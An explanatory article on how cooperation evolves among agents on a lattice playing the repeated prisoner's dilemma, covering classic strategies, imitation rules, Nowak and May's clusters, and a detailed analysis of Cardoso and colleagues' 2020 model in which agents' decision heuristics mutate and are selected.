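# How cooperation evolves on a lattice when decision rules are selected: reciprocity, punishment, memory and mutation

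## What does it mean for cooperation to evolve on a lattice?

In evolutionary game theory, cooperation is an act that lowers the payoff of the agent who performs it and raises another's. The theory studies populations whose members play games using strategies they inherit or copy, and strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common. Agents don't have to work out the best move. Cooperation has evolved when a good share of moves are still cooperative after many generations.

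Many of these models put the population on a lattice, a square grid with one agent on each site, where agents play only their neighbours. Modellers usually give the agents a short list of strategies and see which ones survive. Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Dynamics of heuristics selection for cooperative behavior*, instead let the agents' decision rules mutate and compete. Their model combines the prisoner's dilemma, strategies for repeated play, the grid and a rule for copying success, all of which are much older.

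### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

A player who meets a stranger once earns more by defecting, whether the stranger cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S). If both defect, each gets P, although each would have got R if both had cooperated. For repeated play, modellers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation earns a pair more than taking turns at exploiting each other.

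The donation game is a simple special case. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector does nothing. Hauert and Szabó (2005) use this version in *Game theory and physics*. The other common set of payoffs comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

| Outcome for the player | Symbol | Donation game | Axelrod's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects against a cooperator | T | b | 5 |
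| Both cooperate | R | b − c | 3 |
| Both defect | P | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | S | −c | 0 |

Now take a large well-mixed population, one in which anyone may meet anyone, and let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator playing the donation game earns xb − c on average, because it receives b from a fraction x of its partners and pays c every time. A defector earns xb. The gap is c, and it stays c however many cooperators there are, since a kinder population enriches defectors just as much as cooperators. If strategies grow in proportion to how far they beat the population's average, the share of cooperators obeys the replicator equation, which here reduces to

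dx/dt = −c · x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture of the two types, so cooperators disappear unless the population starts with no defectors.

A cooperator can escape this only if its help reaches other cooperators more often than it would by chance. Hauert and Szabó point out that all known mechanisms for sustaining cooperation depend on such non-random pairing. It can arise because agents discriminate between partners or because their surroundings keep them in one place.

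### Repeated play and the standard strategies

Players can discriminate between cooperators and defectors when they meet the same partner again. In the late 1970s Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated game, with two hundred rounds in each match. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the simplest of the fourteen entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It also won a second tournament, even though the new entrants knew the results of the first.

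A ten-round match with Axelrod's payoffs shows why. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. A player who always defects earns 14 against tit-for-tat, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, while the tit-for-tat player earns 9. Two defectors earn 10 each. Defectors therefore do worse once tit-for-tat is common. When tit-for-tat is very rare, nearly all its matches are against defectors, and it earns about one point less than they do. In a well-mixed population, it must make up more than one player in seventeen before it starts to grow. In general, a tit-for-tat population can hold off defectors when the number of rounds exceeds (T − P)/(R − P), according to Szabó and Fáth's (2007) review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*. With Axelrod's payoffs, that means more than two rounds.

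Two probabilities describe most of the standard strategies: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Always cooperate has p = q = 1, always defect has p = q = 0, and tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat keeps p at or near 1 but raises q above zero, so its players sometimes forgive a defection. This matters because players make mistakes. If one of two strict tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they take turns exploiting each other until another accident breaks the pattern.

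Szabó and Fáth illustrate the competition among such rules with 225 strategies spread evenly over the possible values of p and q. All are equally common at the start, and each grows according to its payoff. Near-unconditional defectors take over first by exploiting the indiscriminate cooperators. Once those cooperators are gone, the defectors earn almost nothing from one another, and the few surviving tit-for-tat players, who still do well together, displace them. Increasingly generous versions then replace strict tit-for-tat until q settles close to one third, the value that theory predicts for these payoffs.

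Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, does not fit the two-number scheme because its players respond to their own last payoff. They repeat their move after T or R and change it after P or S. Suppose one of two such players defects by accident. The victim gets S and switches to defection, while the other gets T and defects again. Both then get P and switch, so cooperation returns two rounds after the mistake. The strategy's weakness is that it cooperates every other round against a steady defector. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, reported that it unexpectedly succeeded in simulations with mutation and selection.

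### The lattice

On a lattice, each agent always plays the same partners. Each site of the square grid holds one agent, which plays the agents on either the four sites that share an edge with its own (the von Neumann neighbourhood) or those four plus the four diagonal sites (the Moore neighbourhood). Cardoso and colleagues use four neighbours. Modellers commonly join the left edge of the grid to the right and the top to the bottom, forming a torus, so that agents on the border have as many neighbours as the rest.

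On a lattice, an agent usually plays its neighbours and also either copies them or loses its site to their offspring. Because a strategy can spread only to adjacent sites, copies of it tend to sit side by side. To measure how much of a result is due to geometry, modellers often repeat the simulation on a random regular network, where each agent has the same number of neighbours as on the lattice but links can join any two agents.

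### Three ways of copying success

The copying step varies more between models than any other part. In every version, a strategy that earns more is more likely to be copied, and much of the literature uses one of three rules.

Under copy-the-best, also called unconditional imitation, each agent adopts the strategy of whoever earned most among itself and its neighbours. No chance enters.

Under payoff-proportional copying, each agent in the neighbourhood, including the site's current occupant, supplies the site's next strategy with probability equal to its share of the neighbourhood's total earnings, so low earners are sometimes copied. Cardoso and colleagues use this kind of rule. Raising each payoff to a power greater than 1 before computing the shares favours high earners more strongly, and as the power grows without limit, the rule becomes copy-the-best.

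The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics, compares only two agents. Agent X picks a random neighbour Y and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−(U_Y − U_X)/K]),

where U_X and U_Y are their earnings and K is the amount of noise. With equal earnings the chance is one half. When K is close to zero X almost always copies a better earner and almost never a worse one, and when K is very large X in effect tosses a coin. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, studied a rule of this type, in which the chance of copying depends on the payoff difference.

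The three update rules can give quite different results for the same neighbourhood. For example, with T = 1.4, R = 1 and P = S = 0, a defector who earned 2.8 might have as neighbours two defectors who also earned 2.8 and two cooperators who earned 3 and 1. Under copy-the-best, the defector is certain to become a cooperator. Under payoff-proportional copying, the chance is 4 in 12.4, or 32%. Under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, it is about 22%, nearly all of it from the one time in four that the defector compares itself with the neighbour who earned 3.

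*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) notes that adding the same amount to every payoff does not affect copy-the-best but changes the outcome of a payoff-proportional rule, while multiplying all payoffs by a constant changes the outcome of the Fermi rule. Models also differ in whether all sites update together, as in populations with distinct generations, or one at a time in random order. The assumption that players copy better earners suits genes better than people. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, observe that such imitation did not emerge in experiments with human players.

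### Mutation and the steady state

Copying can only spread strategies that some agent already has. A strategy is lost for good when the last agent using it disappears, and once all agents share one strategy, nothing can change any more. Physicists call this end point an absorbing state. Every finite population that changes only by random copying may eventually reach one, but the waiting time grows so fast with population size that a large lattice can keep a mixture of strategies for as long as a simulation runs.

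Mutation keeps the population from settling permanently on one strategy. With some small probability, a newborn agent receives an altered strategy, so a lost strategy can return and a uniform population can be invaded. If higher earners had no advantage, mutation would only make the population wander at random among the possible strategies. In a model with both selection and mutation, the outcome depends on how strongly selection counteracts this wandering.

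Modellers mostly report the steady state, the long-run regime in which average cooperation no longer drifts, though it may still fluctuate. They run the population until the effect of the starting arrangement has worn off, then average over a long period. Hauert and Szabó, for instance, averaged over ten thousand to a million updates per site. But under copy-the-best without randomness, the effect may never wear off, because the grid can freeze into a pattern that depends on where the first cooperators were.

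### Nowak and May's clusters

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperation can survive on a lattice without memory, discrimination or any strategy in the usual sense. Each of their agents either always cooperated or always defected. Mutual cooperation scored 1, while mutual defection (P) and cooperating with a defector (S) both scored 0. Nowak and May varied only T, the score for defecting against a cooperator. The tie between P and S makes the dilemma slightly weaker than the strict one, but May reports in *Necessity and Chance*, his 1994 Gibbs Lecture, that a small positive P makes no qualitative difference. Agents played their eight neighbours and also themselves, which May defends by thinking of each player as a group holding territory. Each site then went to the highest scorer in its neighbourhood.

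In a well-mixed population with these payoffs, cooperators die out whenever T is above 1. On the grid, with T between 1.8 and 2, they made up about 32% of the population in the long run for almost any starting mixture. They formed clusters that kept growing, colliding and breaking apart.

Those two limits follow from counting neighbours. Along a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, a cooperator in the front row plays itself and five other cooperators and scores 6. The defector opposite touches three cooperators and scores 3T, so the cooperators take over its site if T is below 2. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5T. It takes over neighbouring sites if 5T exceeds 9, the score of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, which requires T above 1.8. Between these two values, cooperators advance along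 the edges and defectors advance at the corners, and neither side eliminates the other. The cooperators in the interior, who never meet a defector, sustain the block.

Self-play helps cooperators somewhat. Szabó and Fáth show that without it, the range in which both cooperators and defectors can advance moves down to between 1.6 and 1.67. May reports that the two types also coexist with four-site neighbourhoods, on irregular grids, when chance affects who wins, and when sites update one at a time. But the margin can be narrow under such conditions. In Hauert and Szabó's simulations, with four neighbours and the Fermi rule at K = 0.1, cooperators died out once the cost c exceeded about 2.1% of the net benefit b − c, so the benefit had to be about 48 times the cost. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, also note that the lattice helps cooperation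 more under copy-the-best than under rules that involve chance.

May presented the absence of memory as a strength, since few organisms can keep track of past encounters and expect many future ones. But people and many animals do remember, and neighbours who never move away are the easiest partners to remember, so an obvious next step was to add tit-for-tat. *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs* (2009) starts with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players. The tit-for-tat players pay a small cost to monitor their partners. If that cost is low enough, cooperation on the square lattice persists over the whole range of temptation to defect, because groups of tit-for-tat players cooperate among themselves and give defectors nothing to exploit.

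When the modeller chooses the list of strategies and includes tit-for-tat, a simulation can show that a reciprocal strategy persists once it exists, but not whether selection would have produced one or favoured a strategy nobody thought to include. Cardoso and colleagues address this question by giving each agent an inherited heuristic, a rule that turns what the agent remembers about a neighbour into a probability of cooperating. Mutation and copying then determine which heuristics last.

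## How does the heuristic-selection model work?

In the model of Cardoso and colleagues, an agent keeps the same heuristic all its life, and the population changes only because some heuristics leave more copies than others. A generation lasts 100 rounds of play. A program for one run needs these steps:

1. Place 1,024 agents on a square lattice, one to a site and each with four neighbours. Give every agent a chromosome, a string of bits that encodes its heuristic.
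2. In each round, let every agent decide separately for each neighbour whether to cooperate. The heuristic turns what the agent remembers about that neighbour into a probability of cooperating.
3. Pay each agent for its four games and update the memories.
4. After 100 rounds, add up each agent's payoffs.
5. Refill all the sites at the same moment. Each site receives a copy of the chromosome of its present occupant or of one of the four neighbours, and the chance of each candidate is proportional to its total payoff.
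6. In each new copy, flip one bit with the mutation probability.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop after 500,000 generations.

The 1,024 agents fit a 32 by 32 grid with 2,048 links between neighbours, so each generation has 204,800 games and a full run has about 100 billion. Cardoso and colleagues ran every setting 100 times and averaged the share of cooperative moves in the steady state. They varied memory length from 0 to 5 rounds and mutation probability from 0 to 1, and repeated everything on random regular networks with four neighbours per agent.

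In step 2, an agent decides separately for each neighbour, whereas in Nowak and May's lattice an agent treated all its neighbours alike. An agent can therefore retaliate against one defector by refusing to cooperate with it, while still cooperating with the other three.

Cardoso and colleagues borrow vocabulary from genetics and use the chromosome as a convenient way to represent a heuristic that biological or cultural evolution might have formed. They don't suggest that real genomes encode such rules.

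### Payoffs

The payoffs are T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.2 and S = 0, which are Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0 divided by five. Cardoso and colleagues then divide each by four, the number of neighbours, so a single game gives 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 or 0. An agent plays four games per round, so it earns between 0 and 1 per round and between 0 and 100 over a generation of 100 rounds. Its total for a generation is 60 if it and its four neighbours always cooperate, 20 if they all always defect, and 100 if it always defects while its neighbours always cooperate.

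Dividing all payoffs by the same number does not affect copying, because each candidate's share of the neighbourhood's earnings stays the same. It does affect the heuristics, because an agent remembers a neighbour's payoff along with other facts, and the division keeps them all on the same scale, 0 to 1.

Because agents are copied in proportion to their payoffs, adding a constant to every payoff changes selection too. With Axelrod's payoffs, where S = 0, an agent in steady mutual cooperation is three times as likely to be copied as one in steady mutual defection. Adding 5 to each payoff would leave the dilemma intact but reduce that ratio to 8 to 6. The donation game would need a similar shift before it could be used here, because an exploited cooperator would have a negative payoff, which proportional copying can't convert into a probability.

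To check that their results did not depend on these numbers, Cardoso and colleagues also ran a version close to Nowak and May's, with R = 1, P = 0.01, S = 0 and T from 1 to 2, again divided by four. Without memory, cooperation survived only at T = 1, where defecting against a cooperator brings no gain, but with a memory of one round it survived even when T was close to 2.

### What an agent remembers

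An agent stores four facts for each neighbour and each of the last m rounds. Each fact has its own gene, and one further gene, the constant response, does not depend on memory.

| Symbol | Remembered fact about the neighbour | Possible values | Gene that weights it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | None | Always 1 | Constant response |
| C | Whether it cooperated with this agent | 1 if it did, 0 if not | Direct reciprocity |
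| I | The share of its other neighbours with whom it cooperated | 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 | Indirect reciprocity |
| E | Its payoff in that round | 0 to 1 | Payoff |
| D | Whether it defected against this agent | 1 if it did, 0 if not | Punishment |

An agent with memory length m therefore has 1 + 4m genes. With m = 0 it has only the constant response and treats everybody the same. The genes distinguish between facts and between rounds but not between neighbours, so the agent applies the same odds to two neighbours with identical records.

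Agents observe all this without error. This is a strong assumption about the neighbour's payoff and its treatment of others, since an agent must see what happens in games it doesn't play. On a square grid, a neighbour's other partners are never the agent's own neighbours, so the agent learns how its neighbour treats others whom the agent itself will never play. Theorists usually define indirect reciprocity for one-shot encounters in a large well-mixed population, where a player can judge a partner only by reputation. Cardoso and colleagues regard their version as analogous.

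A programmer has to decide whether the count of a neighbour's cooperative moves includes its move towards the agent itself. The definition leaves that move out, so the share covers three partners and can only be a multiple of one third. But *Strategic and Selfless Interactions* (Cardoso, 2020), the doctoral thesis that contains the same model, has a drawing of an agent's memory with shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which would fit a count over all four partners. These numbers may be only illustrative, and the difference is unlikely to matter much, but including the agent would mix a little direct reciprocity into the indirect kind.

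### From memory to a probability

Each gene consists of eight bits, which encode a whole number from −128 to 127 in two's complement. The first bit is worth −128 and the other seven are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 00101000 stands for 32 + 8 = 40. A positive gene makes cooperation more likely when its fact is present, and a negative gene makes it less likely.

To decide, the agent multiplies each remembered fact by its gene and adds the constant response. For m = 1 the score is

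score = constant + direct × C + indirect × I + payoff × E + punishment × D,

and for longer memories the last four terms recur for each remembered round, with separate genes. A logistic function then converts the score into the probability of cooperating:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05 × score)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Fermi rule, applied to a move in the game instead of a decision to copy. A score of 0 gives a cooperation probability of one half. The number 0.05 sets the curve's steepness. Cardoso and colleagues chose it so that the move is almost certain when the score is beyond 100 in either direction, with a cooperation probability of 0.993 at 100 and 0.007 at −100. Adding 20 points to the score multiplies the odds of cooperation by about 2.7.

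The probability of cooperating never reaches 0 or 1, so every agent occasionally makes mistakes. Even an agent without memory whose constant response is the maximum of 127 defects about once in 570 games.

### A worked decision

Suppose an agent with a memory of one round has the genes constant 40, direct 60, indirect 40, payoff −20 and punishment −110. The values are invented, but the signs match those that Cardoso and colleagues found in cooperative populations. How the agent treats a neighbour depends on what that neighbour did in the previous round:

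| The neighbour's last round | C | I | E | D | Score | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with everyone, and everyone cooperated back | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 128 | 0.998 |
| Defected against everyone, and everyone defected back | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −74 | 0.024 |
| Cooperated with this agent, exploited the other three | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 82 | 0.984 |
| Exploited this agent, cooperated with the other three | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | −44 | 0.10 |
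| Stranger, nothing remembered | – | – | – | – | 40 | 0.88 |

The score in the first row is 40 + 60 + 40 − 12 = 128, and in the second 40 − 4 − 110 = −74. The agent is a conditional cooperator that usually cooperates with strangers. The neighbour's treatment of the agent outweighs everything else, and in the third row, the neighbour's exploitation of three other agents barely lowers the score. The payoff gene has little influence at this size because the difference between a prosperous cooperator's 0.6 and a poor defector's 0.2 changes the score by only 8 points.

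Suppose that all the agents in a region have these genes and one of them accidentally defects against a neighbour. The victim remembers that this partner exploited it but cooperated with its three other neighbours, so the victim's chance of cooperating in the next round drops to 0.10 and it probably retaliates. The offender remembers a cooperative partner and cooperates. The pair then falls into the same alternation as two tit-for-tat players. In each round, the injured agent has about a one in ten chance of cooperating anyway, so a single accidental defection leads to roughly ten rounds of alternation.

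Once cooperation is under way, agents slip in only about one in 600 decisions. Slips are much more common when two of these agents first meet. Both cooperate in 78% of first meetings, and in 21% exactly one defects, which starts the alternation. The response to strangers can thus influence far more than one round out of a hundred.

### The first round

Cardoso and colleagues do not state how they fill an agent's memory before the first round or how they draw the chromosomes of the first generation. When they calculate how evolved agents would behave in a single encounter with an unknown partner, they use only the constant response, which amounts to setting all the remembered facts to zero. The last row of the table above follows the same convention, which is the natural reading of the model.

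A blank memory is easy to code incorrectly because C and D must both be 0, although exactly one of them is 1 after any real round. If a programmer stored only C, set it to 0 at the start and calculated D as 1 − C, every stranger would look like a defector. The agent from the worked example would then begin with a score of 40 − 110 = −70 and cooperate with a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.88. Two such agents would nearly always both defect in the first round, and they would seldom recover because each would then have only about a 0.02 chance of cooperating. The error would therefore make a population mostly defect even if the same genes would produce cooperation with the correct coding.

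Longer memories take longer to fill. An agent with m = 5 enters the second round remembering only one round, and its memory is full only from the sixth round on. Until then, the genes for the empty part of its memory have no effect, so it may respond differently to the same behaviour early and late in a generation.

The simulation code is public, and anyone reproducing the numbers should check both starting conditions there. The initial chromosomes probably matter most when the mutation probability is zero, because selection can then act only on what the first generation contained.

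### Two genes for one fact

Direct reciprocity and punishment look like separate motives, a readiness to repay kindness and a readiness to hit back. In the model, though, both genes respond to a single event. C is 1 if the neighbour cooperated with the agent and D is 1 if it did not, so for any remembered round

C + D = 1.

It follows that after a remembered round the constant, direct and punishment genes can affect the decision in only two ways. If the neighbour cooperated, they contribute constant + direct to the score. If it defected, they contribute constant + punishment. In the worked example these sums are 100 and −70. Any other set of genes with the same two sums, and the same indirect and payoff genes, gives exactly the same probabilities in every round but the first:

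| Constant | Direct | Punishment | Sum after cooperation | Sum after defection | Chance of cooperating with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −27 | 127 | −43 | 100 | −70 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 60 | −110 | 100 | −70 | 0.88 |
| 58 | 42 | −128 | 100 | −70 | 0.95 |

Given the same history, the agents in the top and bottom rows would behave identically in 99 rounds out of 100, although their genes alone might suggest that the first is a warm reciprocator that punishes mildly and the second a harsh punisher. Within the allowed range, 86 combinations of gene values give these two sums.

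Cardoso and colleagues conclude that reciprocity and punishment are the main ingredients of cooperation, but they do not discuss this overlap, which follows from their definitions. A positive direct gene and a negative punishment gene together show that an agent cooperates more readily after cooperation than after defection, by 170 points in all three rows. They are not independent evidence for two motives, because the agent would still be a conditional cooperator if the whole gap came from one gene and the other were zero.

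The genes are not wholly interchangeable, because in the first round the chance of cooperating with a stranger depends on the constant alone. Once the constant is known, the direct gene measures how far a cooperative move raises the score above the starting level, and the punishment gene measures how far a defection lowers it. Selection can therefore distinguish between the three rows, but only through the agents' first moves. With longer memories, it can do so in all the early rounds in which part of the memory is still blank. Once the memory is full, the 1 + 4m genes have only 1 + 3m independent effects on behaviour, which is 4 instead of 5 for one remembered round and 16 instead of 21 for five.

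A negative value of the punishment gene makes an agent withhold cooperation from a defector, which gives the agent a higher payoff than cooperating whenever the defector would have defected again. This differs from models of costly punishment, in which agents pay a fee to fine others.

### Reproduction and mutation

At the end of a generation all sites become vacant at the same time, and five candidates compete for each one: the previous occupant and its four neighbours. An agent that earned 20 and whose four neighbours each earned 60 keeps its site with a probability of 20/260, or about 8%. If its neighbours had also earned 20 each, the probability would be 20%. An agent's chances therefore depend on how its earnings compare with its neighbours' earnings, so a heuristic can thrive in one part of the grid while it does badly in another.

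The paper's formula for this step has a misprint. It gives the candidates as the intersection of the site's neighbours with the site itself, which is empty because no agent is its own neighbour, so a program that followed the formula literally would fail. Cardoso's thesis has the union, which matches the verbal description in both texts.

A heuristic can spread by at most one site per generation. If the edges of the grid are joined, the two most distant sites are 32 steps apart, so even a heuristic that won every draw would need 32 generations to cover the lattice. Agents live for exactly one generation and pass on their chromosomes but not their memories, so neighbours start each generation with no memory of each other.

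After copying, each newborn has the chosen probability of a mutation, which flips one bit in its chromosome. At a mutation probability of 0.05, this happens to about 51 of the 1,024 newborns in each generation, and at a probability of 1 it happens to all of them. Even then, agents do not receive random heuristics, because each newborn differs from its parent in only one bit and closely resembles it in most respects.

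The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit changes. In the worked example, the constant response is 40. Flipping one of its five lowest bits gives a number between 32 and 56, and the chance of cooperating with a stranger stays between 0.83 and 0.94. Flipping the bit worth 32 lowers that chance to 0.60, while flipping the one worth 64 raises it to 0.99. Flipping the top bit turns 40 into −88, and the chance falls to about 0.01.

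That last mutation affects more than the agent's opening move, because the constant enters every decision. The score against a neighbour that cooperates with everyone drops from 128 to 0, so the agent now cooperates with such a neighbour only half the time. Flipping the top bit of the punishment gene instead turns −110 into 18, so the agent cooperates with a pure defector 94% of the time and is in effect an unconditional cooperator. A single bit flip can therefore turn the example's conditional cooperator into either a rule that exploits others or a rule that others can exploit.

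If all bits are equally likely to flip, one mutation in eight changes a gene's top bit. Agents with longer memories have more genes, so every mutation alters the constant response when m = 0, but only one in five does when m = 1 and one in twenty-one when m = 5. At the same mutation probability, any given gene therefore mutates less often when memory is longer, which complicates comparisons between memory lengths.

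An agent with m = 1 has 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion chromosomes. A run of 500,000 generations produces 512 million agents, many of them identical, so it covers at most one in two thousand of the possible chromosomes. Many chromosomes differ too little in behaviour for this to matter, but a run still searches in small steps from wherever the population is.

Cardoso and colleagues also tested an extension with one more gene, which weights the genetic similarity between the agent and its neighbour. They measure similarity by the Jaccard index of the two chromosomes, which for strings of bits is usually the number of positions where both have a 1 divided by the number where at least one does. Unlike the four remembered facts, similarity is available from the first round, so even an agent without memory can use it to treat neighbours differently.

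### Earlier models that evolved strategies

Researchers had evolved strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma long before 2020, mostly by encoding them as lookup tables. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used the genetic algorithm, a search method that John Holland had modelled on biological inheritance. Each round between two players has four possible outcomes, so the last three rounds can have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different histories. A strategy's chromosome had 64 genes, each giving the move for one history, and six more that encoded three imaginary rounds before the game. These six genes gave the player a history to use in the first round, and selection could adjust them along with the rest.

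The 70 genes allow about 10²¹ strategies, all of them deterministic. Axelrod evolved a population of 20 for 50 generations, with games of 151 moves. Offspring combined parts of two parents' chromosomes, and about half also carried a mutation. At first the strategies played only against eight fixed programs that represented the field in the second tournament. In most of the 40 runs, the population evolved rules that resembled tit-for-tat and made the same choice it would have made 95% of the time. In eleven runs, the evolved rules did substantially better than tit-for-tat by defecting at the start to find out whom they could exploit. Axelrod doubted that these rules would last in other surroundings, because they depended on a program they could exploit, and its numbers would have shrunk in a real ecology.

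Axelrod then did ten runs in which the twenty strategies played one another, as agents in Cardoso and colleagues' model do. Cooperation fell at first, because few players responded to what their partners did and defection is the best answer to an unresponsive partner. After ten or twenty generations, some players began to reciprocate and earned more from one another than defectors earned, so cooperation recovered. Every player met every other, so mutation and selection had already produced reciprocity from a random start without a lattice.

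Kristian Lindgren's 1991 model kept the idea of inherited instructions, but players sometimes made mistakes, and mutations could lengthen a strategy's memory to cover more past moves. Memory length could therefore evolve, whereas in the 2020 model it is fixed for the whole population at the start of a run.

Cardoso and colleagues argue that table-like strategies are hardly realistic and that intuitive responses are better described as probabilistic decisions based on several cues. The simulations cannot test this psychological claim. A more tangible difference between the two kinds of chromosome is the length they need to remember past rounds. A table grows fourfold with each additional round of memory, so Axelrod's scheme would need more than a thousand genes for five rounds, while the heuristic needs 21 genes, or 168 bits. For three rounds, the table is shorter, at 70 bits against 104.

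The heuristic can take account of how a neighbour treats others and how much it earns, which Axelrod's tables leave out, and it can produce any degree of willingness to cooperate. But it can only add its cues together. Some rules with a longer memory fit this format. With m = 2, for example, an agent whose constant is 100, whose direct genes are 100 and whose punishment genes are −100 will almost always forgive one defection in the last two rounds and almost never forgive two. Other rules, such as win-stay lose-shift, don't fit. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates when both players made the same move in the last round and defects when their moves differed. To follow it, an agent must combine its own last move with its partner's, and none of the genes refers to the agent's own move. The neighbour's payoff depends partly on that move, but it pushes the score in the same direction whether the neighbour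 cooperated or defected, whereas win-stay lose-shift requires opposite directions. None of the trillion or so possible chromosomes therefore encodes win-stay lose-shift, one of the strongest known strategies for the repeated game, so it can never evolve in this model.

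## Which heuristics persist?

With a memory of one round and a mutation probability of 0.05, almost all the agents that survive selection cooperate with cooperators, and most of them defect against defectors.

### The evolved genes

If mutation acted alone, each gene would eventually be equally likely to take any of its 256 values, and about half of all agents would carry a positive value. Departures from that even spread indicate selection. Cardoso and colleagues plotted the values each gene reached at mutation probabilities of 0.05, where most moves are cooperative, and 1, where most are defections.

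| Gene | Mutation probability 0.05 | Mutation probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant response | Mostly positive | Peak at the lowest values |
| Direct reciprocity | Mostly positive | Leans low |
| Indirect reciprocity | Mostly positive | Leans low |
| Payoff | Mildly negative | Leans low |
| Punishment | Strongly negative, with a peak near the minimum | Peak at the lowest values |

The distributions looked much the same on random regular networks and with payoffs close to Nowak and May's (T = 1.2 and T = 1.8).

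At 0.05, a typical agent starts out willing to cooperate. It becomes more willing if the neighbour cooperates with it or with others, and much less willing if the neighbour defects against it. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that the payoff gene also works against defectors, because only they can earn the highest payoffs. The effect is probably small, since even a payoff gene of −50 makes a difference of only 20 points between a defector who exploits all four neighbours and a steady cooperator. The gene also makes agents slightly kinder to a cooperator whom others have exploited, because that neighbour earned little.

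The peak in the punishment gene implies that defection stays common enough for selection to act on it. If everyone always cooperated, the gene would never affect a decision and mutation would scatter its values. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) reports this kind of drift. Its grid also had 1,024 sites, but each agent played eight neighbours and had five genes, which set its probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In cooperative populations, the gene for cooperating after mutual defection drifted until defectors invaded and selection pulled it back.

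At low mutation rates, the average evolved agent in that model cooperated with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation, 0.23 after its partner exploited it, 0.32 after it exploited its partner and 0.45 after mutual defection. Conditional cooperation therefore also evolves with a quite different chromosome. But these agents' response to a cooperative partner depended heavily on their own last move, and after exploiting a partner they tended to defect again. Agents in the heuristic model can hardly evolve this habit because they have no gene for their own last move.

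Selection still acts when every newborn mutates, because otherwise the genes would be spread evenly. The encoding may add to the peaks at the bottom of the range. A gene at −128 is a 1 followed by seven 0s, and no single flip can make it positive, but a gene at −1 becomes 127 if its top bit flips. Extreme values therefore protect a defector's offspring from turning into cooperators, which matters most when all offspring mutate. Cardoso and colleagues describe these agents as more likely to exploit and to punish, but where nearly everyone defects, withholding cooperation from a defector is part of always defecting.

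### Sorting agents into types

It is hard to tell how an agent behaves from its five gene values, so Cardoso and colleagues calculated how each agent would treat an imaginary pure cooperator, which cooperated with everyone in the last round, and an imaginary pure defector, which cooperated with no one. They set the cooperator's payoff to the average earnings of agents in the simulation that had cooperated with all their neighbours, and the defector's to the average earnings of those that had cooperated with none.

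They counted a response as cooperation if its probability was above 0.7 and as defection if it was below 0.3, and treated anything between as random. In terms of the score, the cut-offs are about 17 and −17. Three possible responses to each of two neighbours make nine combinations, and seven of them have names:

| | Cooperates with a pure defector | Random with a pure defector | Defects against a pure defector |
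|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates with a pure cooperator** | Full cooperator | Generous conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator |
| **Random with a pure cooperator** | Undefined | Random | Conditional defector |
| **Defects against a pure cooperator** | Bully | Undefined | Full defector |

At a mutation probability of 0.05 on the lattice, the three types in the top row made up 0.90 of agents on average (standard deviation 0.07). Most of these were conditional cooperators, with small minorities of the other two types. At a mutation probability of 1, full and conditional defectors made up 0.66 of agents (0.038) and conditional cooperators 0.17 (0.022).

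If all genes took random values, roughly 45% of agents would fall in the top row, 13% would be conditional cooperators and 31% would be full or conditional defectors. Selection at a mutation rate of 0.05 therefore doubled the share in the top row. At a rate of 1, it doubled the share of defectors, left conditional cooperators a little above their chance level, and cut all the other types together from 56% to 17%. Conditional cooperators probably persist because they soon stop cooperating with defectors and then earn about as much as defectors do. Cardoso and colleagues credit them with the little cooperation that remains at this mutation rate.

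### What the labels hide

The bands are wide enough that very different agents can get the same label. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.71 after cooperation and 0.29 after defection counts as a conditional cooperator. If two such agents play each other and respond only to each other's last move, they cooperate half the time in the long run, no more than if they chose at random. Agents with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.25 are also conditional cooperators, but two of them would cooperate 96% of the time.

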